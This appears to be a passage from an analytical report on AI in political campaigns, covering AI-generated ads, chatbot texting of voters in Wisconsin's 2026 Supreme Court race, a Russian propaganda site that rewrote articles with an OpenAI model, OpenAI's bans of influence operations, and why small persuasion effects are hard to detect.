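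A campaign could find out more by randomly assigning television markets to see either an AI advertisement or a human-made one with the same accusation, then surveying voters in both groups. Rick Perry's campaign in Texas allowed a similar experiment with ordinary advertising.

### Text conversations with voters

Some campaigns also used AI to exchange text messages with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots because they could talk to more voters than his staff and volunteers could. Campaigns load these systems with approved material and use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds. A Republican strategist told NPR that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

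Use of these systems is growing quickly from a low base. Convos, a company that sells them, told NPR that it worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had about half of the 100 it wanted for 2026. The number of campaigns using AI texting is hard to establish because many clients prefer not to talk about it. Some regard it as a competitive secret, and some worry about how the public will react.

Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes the best-documented case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. A group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, offering to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. More than 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. One of the group's founders said it chose the method after seeing that most residents were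 still unsure whom to support less than two months before the vote. Persuasion should be easier when, as in this election, many voters know little about the candidates.

Taylor won easily, but the group counted only texts and replies, not votes. If the 10,000 conversations had the lasting effect of 5 percentage points that Chen and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates, the conversations gained about 500 votes. The opening text may have mattered as much, since 1.1 million people received it and an effect of only 0.05 points would have gained about 550 votes. To measure either effect, the group would have had to leave a random part of its list untexted and survey both parts afterwards.

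Companies that sell AI texting sometimes offer anecdotes as evidence. One told Campaigns & Elections (*A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*) that some people have longer and more meaningful conversations when they know they are texting with an AI. That may be true of the people who reply, but it doesn't account for people who see the disclosure and delete the message.

A chatbot can also harm the campaign that uses it. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, an article for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Bayar (2026) warns that chatbots may give voters false information or promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. A canvasser can make the same mistake, but a chatbot with a faulty instruction could repeat it in thousands of conversations before anyone notices.

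### Uses that voters never see

Both parties also used AI for work that doesn't appear in advertisements. Axios reported that Republican strategists simulated voters' reactions to events such as the war with Iran and scanned social media for changes in opinion. Democratic fundraisers had AI draft emails as soon as news broke. The results were sometimes poor. One Democratic firm created imaginary donors to test its fundraising emails, then abandoned the tool because the donors behaved like stereotypes.

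About 200 campaigns, including some for school boards, used a tool called CampSight to monitor what chatbots told voters about their candidates. The tool also suggests ways to improve the answers, such as publishing full policy proposals on the campaign's website. This may be one of the most useful things a little-known candidate's campaign can do with AI, because a chatbot may have few other pages to draw on. Jordan Haines, whose organisation's advocacy arm runs CampSight, told Shuham that chatbots' answers also influence how candidates think about their own positions.

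### A propaganda site before and after AI

Covert propaganda is harder to study because its operators hide what they do. DC Weekly, a Russian propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet, gave researchers a rare chance to compare output before and after the operators adopted AI. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study by Morgan Wack and colleagues, who collected nearly 23,000 articles from April to November 2023.

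At first the site mostly copied articles from far-right and Russian state media. From 20 September 2023 it began rewriting them, and some articles still contained the operators' instructions to an OpenAI model. In a few of these instructions, the operators asked for a particular slant, such as criticism of American support for Ukraine. Daily output more than doubled, and the range of topics nearly doubled. The site added more stories on crime, gun violence and international affairs, which made it look more like an ordinary newspaper. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other, unseen changes could have contributed.

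In a test of persuasion, 880 American adults read articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from before or after the change. They rated how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Both kinds of article persuaded people, and neither rating differed significantly between them. If half the participants read each kind, the margin of error would be about 0.13 SD, so the test could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

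The earlier articles were a demanding comparison because professional journalists and propagandists had written many of them. AI apparently matched their work while producing articles much faster. But survey participants read what researchers give them. Outside a survey, doubling the articles on a site that few people visit could barely change its influence.

### Operations that OpenAI detected

OpenAI has repeatedly banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns since 2024. In August 2024 it banned accounts from an Iranian operation called Storm-2035, which had used ChatGPT to write short social media comments and articles for websites posing as news outlets. OpenAI found that most of the social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments.

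That result fits the view that distribution limits propaganda more than writing does, though one operation is a small sample. An official denial of a false claim is evidence that the claim spread, because governments seldom respond to claims nobody has noticed. It doesn't show that people believed the claim, and the denial may bring it to a wider audience.

OpenAI can report only the operations it detects among its own users, so it misses operators who run freely available models on private computers. Careless operators are also easier to detect. Wack and colleagues could date DC Weekly's use of AI because its staff had left their instructions to the AI in published articles, and a more careful site might have escaped notice. The known cases may therefore make covert AI persuasion look clumsier than it is. The large networks of coordinated AI accounts that some researchers forecast would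 be even harder to count.

### Why small effects stay hidden

If AI had moved an election by 10 points, the candidates it hurt would have done far worse than similar candidates elsewhere, and analysts would probably have noticed. A much smaller shift could decide a close race without anyone being able to detect it. If AI had persuaded 0.4% of Arizona's voters to switch from one presidential candidate to the other in 2020, the margin would have changed by about 27,000 votes, more than twice Biden's lead.

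No one could detect a shift of 0.4 points from an election result, because final polls often miss the margin by several points, and the economy, the candidates and turnout all change from one election to the next. Even an experiment that recorded every participant's vote would need about 245,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

The record is also most informative about the uses of AI that are easiest to see. Journalists and researchers can collect deepfakes, and voters often recognise them, but the most persuasive chatbots in experiments worked by supplying many facts in a private conversation. A voter who changed sides after such a conversation would not appear in a fact-checker's count or an estimate of advertising spending.
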